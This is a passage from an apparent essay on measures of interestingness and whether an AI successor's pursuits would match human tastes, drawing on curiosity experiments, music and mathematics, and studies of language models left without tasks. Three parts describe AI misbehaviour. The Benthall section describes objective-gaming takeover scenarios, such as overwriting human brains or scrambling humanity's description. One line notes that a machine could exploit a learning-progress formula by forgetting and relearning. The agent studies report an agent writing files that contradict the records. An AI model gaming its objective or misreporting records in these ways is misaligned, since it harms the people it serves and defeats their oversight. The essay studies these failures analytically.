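Depth may also miss some things we would call rich. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that a highly organized object can have low depth if its organization lies in a long description that is quick to carry out.

### A billion years of scrambling

A bigger problem is that dull things can be very deep. The digits in the last row of the table may be an example, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to them. Bennett also describes an algorithm whose output is certain to be deep. It runs every possible computation up to an enormous time limit and prints the first string that they are all very unlikely to produce. No physical computer could finish this, but a successor could do something similar on a smaller scale.

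Suppose the successor takes a 256-bit number, scrambles it with a function like those used in cryptography, and keeps scrambling the result for a billion years, writing down the current number once a century. The resulting ten million numbers would fit on a memory stick and look random. Assuming the scrambling has no shortcut, a short program can reproduce the file only by repeating the whole billion-year computation. A program that took half as long would have to contain about half the numbers outright, which is more than a billion bits of ad hoc assumptions. The file is therefore extremely deep, but nobody would want to read it.

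Some people have nevertheless proposed depth as a measure of value. Delahaye and Vidal, in *Universal ethics*, recommend preserving, increasing and promoting organized complexity, which they measure by logical depth. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, considers a similar view because it would not depend on human preferences. The view also explains why destroying the last copy of a good book is especially bad. But he points out that a nuclear weapon is complex too, and suggests also counting the complexity it destroys. He also worries that a crowd of happy people might count for little more than one happy person, as extra copies of a book add little to the first, and replies that people's experiences hardly overlap.

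These answers don't help with the scrambled file, which harms nobody and duplicates nothing. A commenter on *Complexity based moral values*, a LessWrong post by a user called Dmytry, points out that people value complex things, but complexity is a result of what they value and "not something to strive for in and of itself."

### Worlds that reward study at every scale

An observer finds nothing in the scrambled file until they discover how it was made, and then there is nothing left to find. A biologist, by contrast, can study living things as proteins, cells, organs, animals and whole forests, and each level has patterns that are hard to see from the one below. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call objects with patterns at many levels *scale-free*, and think that the weather, the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life are scale-free too.

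The rules of the Game of Life are hardly longer than those of tic-tac-toe, yet players have built working computers out of its moving shapes, so in principle it can contain any other game. But most random starting patterns soon settle into a scatter of still blocks and blinking lines, so a successor would have to choose its starting patterns well to get anything better.

Being scale-free is closer than depth to what we mean by a rich domain, but how to define a prior that favors it is still an open problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that artificial data may allow some early progress and then no more. A successor that invented its own puzzles could easily spend its time on puzzles with the same limit.

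The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has spent decades running very simple programs. One of them, Rule 30, uses a row of cells, as Rule 110 does. When the row starts with a single black cell, the column below that cell looks random, and nobody knows a quick way to predict it. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram conjectures that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, which would make a turbulent stream's computations as sophisticated as a brain's.

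If Wolfram is right, the universe of possible programs is full of elaborate behavior, and nearly all of it means nothing to us. He thinks the brain's computations differ from the rest in their connection to human purposes and history. A successor could explore other programs forever and might find surprising structure in many of them, but it would have no particular reason to study the tiny fraction we care about.

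### Measuring depth from where humanity stands

One way to make it visit that part is to build human history into the measure, as the researcher Sebastian Benthall proposed in *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*. He wanted a goal that an all-powerful machine could pursue without ending human history, and was willing to leave utopia for later.

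Let *D*(*u*) be the depth of a future universe *u*, and let *D*(*u*/*h*) be the work needed to produce it given a description of humanity, *h*. Benthall first suggested maximizing *D*(*u*/*h*) / *D*(*u*). Critics replied that a machine might overwrite human brains with a program that solves logic puzzles, or use people as parts of a giant computer. Benthall thought the formula would penalize these futures for their great overall depth. He hoped it would favor a "Montessori World", where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition.

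But the ratio is at its highest when knowing about humanity is no help in producing the future, which is the opposite of what he wanted. Benthall accepted that something was seriously wrong with his formulas and offered a new one in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

*g*(*u*) = *D*(*u*) − *D*(*u*/*h*)

*g* is the work saved by starting from humanity instead of from scratch. If gray goo has replaced everything human, that head start is useless and *g* is about zero. If human culture has continued for thousands of years, *g* is large, because anyone reconstructing that future from scratch would have to redo human history first.

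A commenter concluded that the machine would repeatedly scramble the description of humanity. Nobody could reproduce the result without the description, so *g* would be large, but the result would contain nothing recognizably human. Another objected that the proposal relied almost entirely on *h*, and that anyone who could write a full description of humanity might as well tell the machine to preserve it.

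The slow growth law suggests a further problem. Knowing about humanity can save, at most, roughly the work that went into producing humanity. An archive of *h* on a disk already saves all of that work, since reading the disk is much faster than recreating its contents. So the formula gives about the same score to a flourishing civilization, a scrambled record of one, and a disk that nobody is left to read.

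### Chess from the outside

We should be careful about calling a successor's pursuits narrow, because some of ours would look just as narrow to a stranger. A chess master may spend fifty years moving six kinds of piece around 64 squares, and well-controlled studies have found little sign that learning chess makes people better at anything else. To someone who knew only the rules, the master might look a lot like Peer.

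Recreational mathematics would look odder still. The mathematician G. H. Hardy mentioned that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089). He thought this would amuse amateurs but offer little to a mathematician. A critic of Dmytry's post suggested a deliberately silly source of happiness: finding that the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars seen on the way to work is prime. A puzzle column could plausibly print that too.

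People also enjoy things that teach them very little. Commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* mentioned bowling, playing Mario Kart thousands of times, and a musician who has completely analyzed a Bach partita and still loves it. One asked whether the essay described the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) separates the fun of learning something new from the fun of the process. For example, Euler already knew that there are infinitely many primes, but could still enjoy finding a different proof. The paper adds that other minds might have fun doing things that humans find tedious.

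Chess and tic-tac-toe still differ in a way that doesn't depend on taste. A child can learn everything important about tic-tac-toe in an afternoon, while chess players have been improving for centuries. An outsider who enjoyed neither game could discover this by checking whether experienced players keep beating less experienced ones. We could apply the same test to a successor's games. If players stopped improving at a game after a day but kept playing it for a million years, we would have some grounds for calling it empty.

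A game could pass the test and still not interest us. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier win of this kind, more than 200 moves long, that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. A successor might see plans and themes in moves that look aimless to us. Even though we invented the game, we would be unable to tell whether the successor was enjoying a masterpiece or doing much the same thing over and over.

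It also matters how much of a civilization one narrow pursuit takes up. Another commenter on *Complex Novelty* noted that Peer turned to table legs because his exoself picked them, not because he had run out of better things to do. A civilization of a billion Peers, each with a vocation chosen at random, would at any moment include composers, mathematicians and brain scientists as well as carvers, which isn't so different from ours. A civilization would be worse if all its members found every new table leg fascinating and had no exoself to move them on.

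## How well the measures match what people find interesting

The optimist's third premise was that humans would find varied and intricate pursuits interesting. This seems obvious for chess but doubtful for table legs. Psychologists have tested formal measures of novelty by giving people several things to explore and recording what they choose. If one of these measures described human curiosity well, a successor that followed it would have at least something in common with us.

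### What monsters like to eat

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played a game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature gave the answer, so a monster with a big flame liked fries and one with a small flame liked salad. Another family added an irrelevant feature, and a harder one required the player to combine two features. In the last family, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn.

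After 15 practice turns with each family, players had 250 turns to spend as they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 heard only that they could choose freely. A player who picked families at random would have spent 25% of the turns on each.

| Family | Share of turns, told to learn | Share of turns, free to choose |
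|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn spent the most time on the one family that could not be learned. The people with no instructions didn't avoid it either, although 52 of them mastered all three learnable families.

Ten and colleagues then worked out what best predicted each person's choices. They gave every family a score that changed from turn to turn:

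score = *a* × recent success + *b* × recent improvement

Recent success is the number of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and recent improvement is the difference between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights *a* and *b* vary from person to person. Using both terms best explained the choices of 71% of the people with instructions and 74% of those without, even after a penalty for the extra term. Of the people who mainly followed improvement, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose the family where they were making the most mistakes.

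This is good evidence that learning progress affects what people choose, though not in the same way for everyone. The average weight on improvement was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with standard deviations above 0.6. Many people must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family just as they were getting better at it.

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found a similar mixture. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there. When they moved, they favored places where they expected to learn a lot and places that looked new.

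Psychologists still disagree about what people track when they find something interesting. *The Curious U* (2025) points out that the learning-progress theory has no agreed formula. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, want the formula to ignore whether performance rises or falls, so that getting worse at something would be as good a reason to return to it as getting better. That might suit people, but a machine could exploit it by forgetting and relearning. According to *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026), people are no less curious when they expect an answer to take more effort, whereas a drive to learn as much as possible per hour would weaken.

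### People get stuck on noise too

The surprise-seeking machines got stuck watching a noisy television. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens to people, using a maze made of 61 pictures. Players clicked one of three disks below each picture to bring up another picture. Three of the pictures were prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and players had to reach a prize five times. Eight pictures made up the route to the prizes and a couple of traps along the way.

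The other 50 pictures worked like a television with random channels. In each of them, two disks led at random to another of the 50, and the third always led back to the main route.

The researchers arranged the maze so that each player would almost certainly find the same prize every time. Everyone knew what the three prizes were worth, so players who had found 2 francs had a good reason to look for something better, while those who had found 4 francs had none.

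The 2-franc players kept going back to the random pictures, and their searches got no shorter between the second round and the fifth. An ideal seeker of information gain would have worked out how the random part behaved and lost interest. People spent less time among the random pictures when the prize was more valuable (a correlation of about −0.5), but some of the 4-franc players still went there, although they had no money to gain by it. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 players could draw the entire route from the traps to the last picture before the prizes, so most of them weren't lost.

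Modirshanechi and colleagues compared the players with four programs that differed only in what they sought apart from money. The program that sought rarely visited pictures came closest to human behavior. The one that sought information gain came second, ahead of one that sought surprise and one with no curiosity. The best program predicted more than 40% of people's clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers say it may be better understood as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think. But an earlier study from the same group, *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), also found that rarity explained people's exploration best. People headed for places they had seldom visited even when they were perfectly sure how to get there.

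So people, like machines, can get stuck on noise. But the random pictures were more appealing than static because each one showed something different and the player could always ask for another. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to scrolling through videos on social media. The players also lost no money by wandering, and most of those who wandered a lot were hoping for a bigger prize.

This result makes a successor that loves noise seem a little more human, but it doesn't make the noise more worthwhile. Many people who spend an evening scrolling later wish they had done something else.

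### Babies and boxes

Instructions and money can change what adults explore, but not what babies look at. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged 7 or 8 months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly to reveal either a toy or nothing, and the animation stopped once the infant had looked away for a second. They used a simple statistical model, given the same events the infant had seen, to calculate the surprise of each new event in bits.

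The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, which corresponds to an event with a 42% chance of happening. Raising the square of the surprise by one standard deviation, which roughly means moving away from the middle, increased the chance of looking away by only 5%, and this was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The increase was 43% in a second experiment, where 30 infants watched three boxes and the model took the order of events into account.

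In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found that rhesus monkeys also pay most attention to moderately surprising events, even without a reward for doing so. The researchers suggest that evolution has preserved this strategy for guiding attention.

A taste for moderate surprise might come from a wish to learn, because a learner gets little from what it already knows or can't yet make sense of. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) measured surprise and learning separately. The researchers showed 8-month-olds a shape that vanished and reappeared in one of four places, usually the same one. The 60 infants in the final sample looked longer when the new position would change an ideal observer's beliefs more. Surprise had no detectable effect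 of its own (*p* = 0.37). The infants also looked longer when the whole sequence was harder to predict.

The infants in this study therefore behaved more like seekers of information gain than the adults in the picture maze did. The measure that fits best seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on age. Nobody has found one formula that describes human curiosity in general, so a successor that followed any single formula would have a simpler curiosity than ours.

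### Pop songs reduced to chords

Music is a better test of Schmidhuber's theory, because he used the theory to explain why people enjoy some songs more than others. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) analyzed ratings from 39 people, who used a slider to show how pleasant they found each chord in 30 American hits from 1958 to 1991. A program that had learned from hundreds of such songs calculated how surprising each chord was and how uncertain a listener should have been just before hearing it.

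On average, listeners liked surprising chords less. When uncertainty was average, a chord one standard deviation more surprising was 0.31 standard deviations less pleasant. In the same model, this drop is about 0.21 when the listener is one standard deviation more certain than usual, and about 0.42 when the listener is one standard deviation less certain.

Cheung and colleagues had already analyzed these ratings in 2019. According to *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*, they found that listeners enjoyed a chord most when they were unsure what was coming and the chord was unsurprising, or when they felt sure and it surprised them.

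*Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for melodies. Twenty-four people rated 50 excerpts of about 30 seconds each. They preferred excerpts with low uncertainty and moderate surprise, or with high uncertainty and low surprise. A model with both measures explained about half the variation in liking, though part of that half came from differences between the listeners.

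Gold and colleagues think this pattern reflects the pleasure of learning. If you feel certain but are wrong, you discover that you have more to learn, and if you are unsure but guess right, you discover that your guess was a good one. This is plausible, but Cheung and colleagues say researchers have yet to show that music is rewarding because it lets people improve their predictions.

Many psychologists expect liking to follow an inverted U, rising with complexity and then falling. *Surprise, liking and error perception in musical listening* mentions 35 results that showed only a rise or only a fall, among the many counted in favor of this theory. These fit the theory because each could be half of the U. But the theory is hard to refute if a rise, a fall, or a rise followed by a fall can all fit it.

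Some newer studies find the whole curve, but not for every kind of complexity or every listener. In *The pleasurable urge to move to music* (2025), 148 people got the most pleasure from moderately complex rhythms, but the relationship between harmonic complexity and pleasure was closer to a straight line. *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music* (2024) found that notes of intermediate probability were the most pleasant overall. More creative people preferred these notes, while less creative people preferred the most probable ones. *Music and awe* (2026) describes a study in which people without musical training liked simple chords best, while musicians tended to prefer complex ones.

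This variation fits Schmidhuber's theory, since what a listener can learn from a piece depends on what the listener already knows. But it counts against the third premise. If a few years of piano lessons can change which chords a person enjoys, a mind with our kind of curiosity but a million times our experience might like nothing that we like, and enjoy music in which no human could hear any pattern.

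### Serious theorems and famous numbers

Mathematicians have thought a lot about which truths are interesting, because they have an endless supply to choose from. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy gave two examples of facts that don't matter. One is that 8712 and 9801 are multiples of their own reversals (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089). The other is that 153, 370, 371 and 407 are the only numbers above 1 that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits. He contrasted these with two theorems from ancient Greece, that there are infinitely many primes and that no fraction equals the square root of 2.

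Hardy called the Greek theorems "serious", meaning that the ideas they connect are significant, which for him meant general and deep. A serious theorem didn't have to be useful, since he thought most good mathematics had no practical consequences. The fact about cubes leads to no further mathematics, and it is true only because we write numbers in base ten.

None of the measures distinguishes serious theorems from curiosities. An agent that had already found a billion primes would gain almost nothing from a proof that there are infinitely many, as with Fermat's rule about sums of two squares. The fact about cubes might well surprise it more. We could try to define seriousness as the amount of other mathematics that a theorem helps to explain, which is closer to what Hardy had in mind, but someone would still have to decide which mathematics is worth explaining. Hardy's taste was also that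 of a professional, so it doesn't represent the amateurs who enjoy such curiosities.

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Neil Sloane began compiling in the 1960s, gives a broader record of mathematical taste. It lists sequences that people thought worth submitting, such as the primes and the squares. In *Sloane's Gap* (2011), Nicolas Gauvrit, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil counted how often each whole number appears in the encyclopedia. They expected numbers that short programs can produce to appear most often, because such numbers occur in more of the sequences that simple rules generate. Larger numbers should then be rarer on the whole, with exceptions such as 2¹⁰, and the counts follow this trend.

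But when they plotted the counts, the points formed two bands with a clear gap between them. The upper band consists mostly of primes, squares and numbers with many factors. The gap didn't appear when they generated sequences from random formulas. They concluded that it comes partly from culture. Mathematicians have long been fascinated by primes, so they keep inventing sequences that involve them. 10⁹ also gets more attention than 9¹⁰ because we write numbers in base ten.

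Kolmogorov complexity can't settle whether primes are so special that any intelligent species would notice them, because for small numbers it depends heavily on the choice of programming language. Primes would be simple in a language with a built-in command for listing them. So the gap may reflect which ideas our mathematicians treat as basic, and a successor that treats other ideas as basic might have a gap in a different place.

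*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra et al., 2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting math problems were with ratings by online volunteers and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many of the models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting. But most of the models didn't reproduce the range of human opinion, and their reasons matched people's only weakly.

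Even the broad agreement is weak evidence that minds in general would agree with us, since these models learned from human writing. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) used a language model to write and improve programs that score how interesting a mathematical object is. These programs guided a search for new concepts better than hand-written measures did. But the test was how much elementary number theory and related mathematics the search rediscovered, so the standard was again what humans had already found worth studying.

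### Asking a machine what humans would like

Engineers who want AI systems to keep learning new skills indefinitely have run into the limits of formal measures. Such a system has to pick its own tasks. Rewarding it for learning progress rules out tasks that are impossible or too easy, but leaves countless tasks that are learnable but dull, such as collecting three logs, and then four, after learning to collect two.

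In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues proposed asking a language model which tasks are worth learning. They reasoned that people write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that writing should have learned the difference. The system first finds tasks on which the agent is making progress, and the language model then picks those that seem new and worthwhile given what the agent can already do. In simulated worlds, including a simplified version of Minecraft, agents trained this way did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

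Later systems give the language model more to do. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has it write the code for new worlds and goals, such as an obstacle course that the agent must finish without touching anything red. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) has it choose which places the agent has already reached are promising enough to return to.

OMNI works because it uses a language model to judge, as a person would, whether a task is meaningfully new. Collecting four logs instead of three is technically a new task, but a person would consider it a repeat, and the model classifies it as one. The need for this model implies that learning progress alone isn't enough to avoid dull tasks. The test also favored human taste, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks in the game counted as interesting.

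Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this approach works in practice, but doubt how far it will generalize. They say OMNI in effect selects for what a human would want to learn next, which may be wrong for a machine. Humans and current AI systems know different things and learn in different ways, so one may learn nothing from what teaches the other. The language model also has no special insight into what it could itself learn. In a January 2026 version of their paper, they call its judgment an "external social heuristic". They want machines that can assess their own potential for insight, including in areas where human intuition is no guide.

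If they are right, engineers who want the most capable learner have a reason to remove the human standard that OMNI adds. A successor built this way would be curious about whatever improved it. Human tastes might guide it early on, but nothing in the method would preserve them.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also think general intelligences, human or artificial, may eventually converge on a shared idea of what is interesting. They don't argue for this at length, and they warn against assuming that today's language models are already close to it. There is some reason to take the possibility seriously, since all minds live in the same universe with the same mathematics, and none has unlimited time to think. Infants and monkeys also both prefer moderately surprising events, though they may have inherited the preference from a common ancestor.

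Minds that follow the same rule for choosing what to study could still be interested in different things. A baby, a concert pianist and an AI successor could all follow the rule "study whatever you can learn the most from next", and each would study something different. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe interestingness as a relation between an object and what the learner already knows, so minds would also need to know roughly the same things to find the same objects interesting. This might happen if every mind eventually learned everything important, but they would then have little left to find interesting.

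What agents find interesting might instead depend on their society. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss the idea that agents are impressed by things that are hard to make, because such things prove how much work went into them. They reply that each member of the society still has to judge what will lead to further progress, so this doesn't explain what makes something interesting. Impressiveness would also be a poor guide to what humans like, since a file that took a billion years of scrambling to produce would count as very impressive even if people found it dull.

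### Subjects, people and stakes

Most of these experiments deliberately leave out much of what makes things interesting to people. Kidd and colleagues used boxes and toys because infants have built-in preferences for things such as faces and speech, which the researchers say can dominate attention. They relied on such a preference themselves when they played an animation of a laughing baby before each trial to get the infant to look at the middle of the screen.

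Cheung and colleagues removed the words, the tune and the singer from their songs to study the chords alone. One of the songs was "Ob-La-Di, Ob-La-Da" by the Beatles, but when asked afterwards, no listener correctly named any song or artist. The measures can partly predict how pleasant those chords were, but they can't explain why millions of people wanted to hear the original song, or why some of them cared who wrote it.

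Outside the laboratory, people are mostly curious about other people. Robin Dunbar, Anna Marriott and Neil Duncan listened in on relaxed conversations for *Human Conversational Behavior* (1997) and found that most of the talk was about personal relationships and experiences. Much of this talk is neither intricate nor very new. For example, we want to know how a friend's quarrel with her sister ended even if it followed the same course as their last three.

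The measures predict part of human curiosity. Once a person has settled on a subject, information gain or learning progress can help predict which part of it they will turn to and when they will get bored. But the measures don't predict which subject the person will choose, so a successor could get bored at the same point we would and still spend all its time on subjects we would never take up.

The measures also don't account for what is at stake, though in the picture maze a difference of two francs was enough to change how long people searched. Suppose a woman is waiting for the result of a biopsy, and the odds that she has cancer are even. The result will give her one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, but it matters more to her than anything else she could learn that day, and it would matter nearly as much to her family. A successor that cared only about information would have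 no more reason to read the result than to toss a coin.

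## What present AI systems turn to when left to choose

The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it by people. Further training, called *post-training*, then shapes the model into an assistant with a particular character. If an AI successor descends from systems like these, its pursuits may owe more to what people have written about than to any formula for curiosity based on surprise or compression.

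Nobody can observe a curious AI successor yet, but researchers have given current models free time or a choice of tasks and recorded what the models did.

### Two Claudes in conversation

In 2025 Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended instructions, such as "You have complete freedom." According to the system card, a report Anthropic published with the model, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence in 90–100% of the conversations. They went on to thank each other profusely. By the 30th turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with some Sanskrit, rows of emoji or blank messages.

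Anthropic also counted how often certain words appeared in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" and "dance" each appeared in at least 99% of them. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher recalls a "surreal night" of reading such transcripts and finding that basically all of them followed the same course, with differences in flavor.

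Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The company had not trained the model to behave this way. Even when safety tests gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of them. But when the two copies could end their conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the bliss state.

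One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji, about nine tenths of all the spirals in the 200 conversations. A long row of spirals is as regular as the string that repeats "01", so it would not count as novel by any of the measures. These models drifted toward repetition, whereas surprise-seeking agents get stuck on noise. A plausible explanation is that a language model writes what is likely to come next, and after a hundred spirals the most likely next symbol is another spiral.

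Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a similar explanation from Scott Alexander. In his account, each copy reflects the other's positive tendencies back in a slightly stronger form, so a small bias grows with every turn.

Later Claude models seemed to have lost the habit, but this depended on the test. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, found spiritual behavior in only 5% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but in 98% when a single copy talked to itself. The single-copy figure fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, although other kinds of monologue, including one that offered a menu of topics, could still bring the behavior back.

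### Which tasks the models prefer

Anthropic has also measured preferences by offering a model two tasks at a time and asking it to do whichever it prefers. These choices give each task a rating, as wins and losses do for chess players. The options for Claude Opus 4 included doing nothing, which rated higher than 87.2% of the harmful tasks and 7.9% of the beneficial ones. The model preferred tasks that let it respond freely, and it slightly preferred easy ones. Its favorites included designing a whimsical deep-sea creature and writing a guide to building a cheap water filter.

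Opus 4 showed no consistent preference among topics in this test, even though it talked about consciousness in every free conversation. The test's categories, such as science and the humanities, may have been too broad to reveal an interest in consciousness.

Newer models prefer more ambitious tasks. *Task Preferences*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's choices correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any other model tested. Mythos Preview was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for complex tasks with room for independent exploration.

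Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers a tournament with 3,640 tasks. The table summarizes the 20 tasks that each of five models preferred most.

| Model | Favorite tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Ethical and personal dilemmas; AI introspection; inventing worlds and languages |
| Sonnet 5 | Everyday rescues; urgent debugging; ethical dilemmas |
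| Opus 5 | Mathematics under constraints; stories and invented languages; AI alignment and reports about itself |
| Mythos 5 | Stories, invented worlds and languages; urgent technical problems; AI alignment and introspection |
| Mythos 5.1 | AI alignment and introspection; urgent mathematics and statistics; urgent creative and personal help |

In a second test, Anthropic varied one feature of a task while keeping the others fixed. Mythos 5.1 preferred inventing something to reproducing existing knowledge, and the more invention a task involved, the more it liked the task, with no sign of a limit. It also liked having a say in how a task turned out, and it slightly favored harder tasks, though not the very hardest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model welfare assessment for Mythos 5.2, released in November, "contained few surprises."

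The models' taste for invention gives some support to the optimistic view, and people would recognize everything in the table as worth doing. But the researchers supplied the tasks, and most were things a user might plausibly ask for. *Task Preferences* reports that helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the strongest predictors of what the models chose. The test therefore mostly measures what a good assistant would like to do for someone, which might have little to do with what it would do alone.

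### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the computer scientist Stefan Szeider ran six models as agents with no task and told them they could do what they wanted. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself that started the next one. It could also store memories and message a human operator, who only replied to its messages.

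Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups: carrying out a project, running experiments on oneself, and philosophizing about one's own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, an o3 agent read about how ants follow scent trails to food. It came up with "negative pheromones" that mark paths to avoid, worked out equations and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run the code, so it traced through the program by reasoning and found four bugs. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle and called this a fascinating result. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus to Conway's Game of Life to Gödel's theorems. When the operator questioned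 the last connection, it admitted to preferring "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections."

Many people would enjoy reading about these, and the ant project is closer to what the optimists want than anything the surprise-seekers did. But 11 of the 18 agents spent their free time studying themselves, and the experiment may have encouraged this. Their instructions began by describing their strange existence in cycles, and they had only their own memory and an operator to interact with, which might lead a person to turn inward too.

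Each model may also have behaved consistently partly because Szeider set its *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, at or near zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok ran at zero and still did something different each time.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents something to look at besides themselves, in the form of four folders of realistic files. The folders covered a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing, a college's course catalog and the monitoring of local waterways. Each folder contained real problems to find, such as gaps in the records. Ten models explored them in 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, with instructions such as "Do what you want."

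The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. They spent about 18 turns per run rereading files they had already read. The files changed only if the agent changed them, so rereading could teach an agent only what it had missed the first time. An agent with any of the formal curiosity drives would have stopped much sooner.

The models behaved very differently. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything. Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but in more than half of all its runs it wrote only boilerplate. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once and finished on turn 9. In another, Mistral Small was still repeating itself on turn 50, when it reread the introductory file it had opened on turn 1.

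The models spent only about three turns per run reflecting on themselves or on philosophy, and about two in a comparison folder that was almost empty. So not every language model without a task shows the tendency to introspect that Szeider saw.

Part of this idleness probably comes from training models to wait for orders. In 32.4% of the runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. The result may also not hold for larger or newer models, since most of the ten tested were small or more than a year old. In a further test, Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to check the files for what needed doing. Nine of the original models worked on one of the real problems in 3.1% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, did so in 87% of its runs, though in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

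Agents in a longer experiment also showed little initiative. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents for months as they talked to people and to one another on the chat service Discord. At first they did almost nothing except react to people, and as more agents joined, they also reacted to each other. They still started little on their own. *OpenLife* attributes this partly to inadequate machinery for sustained work and partly to a world that gave the agents almost no way to earn anything.

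### How much variety there would be

The optimist's second premise was that a curious successor's pursuits would be varied. Conversations in which one word turns up 96 times give some reason to doubt this. Ko and Geiping looked for the same kind of convergence in other models. They had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and represented each message's content as a list of 384 numbers. They then subtracted the average for each topic, which left mainly the differences in how the agents talked.

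When both debaters were copies of one model, their messages started out much like those of other models but gradually settled into a manner particular to that model, whatever the subject. Ko and Geiping measured this by dividing the typical squared distance from a model's final messages to those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final messages. The ratio was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.5 to about 4.1. The pattern remained when the researchers told the agents to discuss the topic without taking sides.

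In debates between different models, each tended to move toward its partner's usual region, though to different degrees. Claude Haiku drew the others toward itself, and they picked up some of its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

*OpenLife* gives another reason for hope. Between early April and mid-May, the writing its six agents did on their own became easier to tell apart, and it stayed distinct through June, because the agents had developed different concerns. They all sounded alike only in conversation. People are somewhat similar, since colleagues with very different hobbies can write nearly identical emails.

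The variety of a successor civilization's interests may therefore depend on how many different systems it started from and how much they talked to each other. A trillion copies of Claude Opus 4 in constant contact might all have shared one interest. The interests of a mixture of models that worked separately would probably be more varied, though one persuasive model might still pull the rest toward its own habits.

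### Interests inherited from human writing

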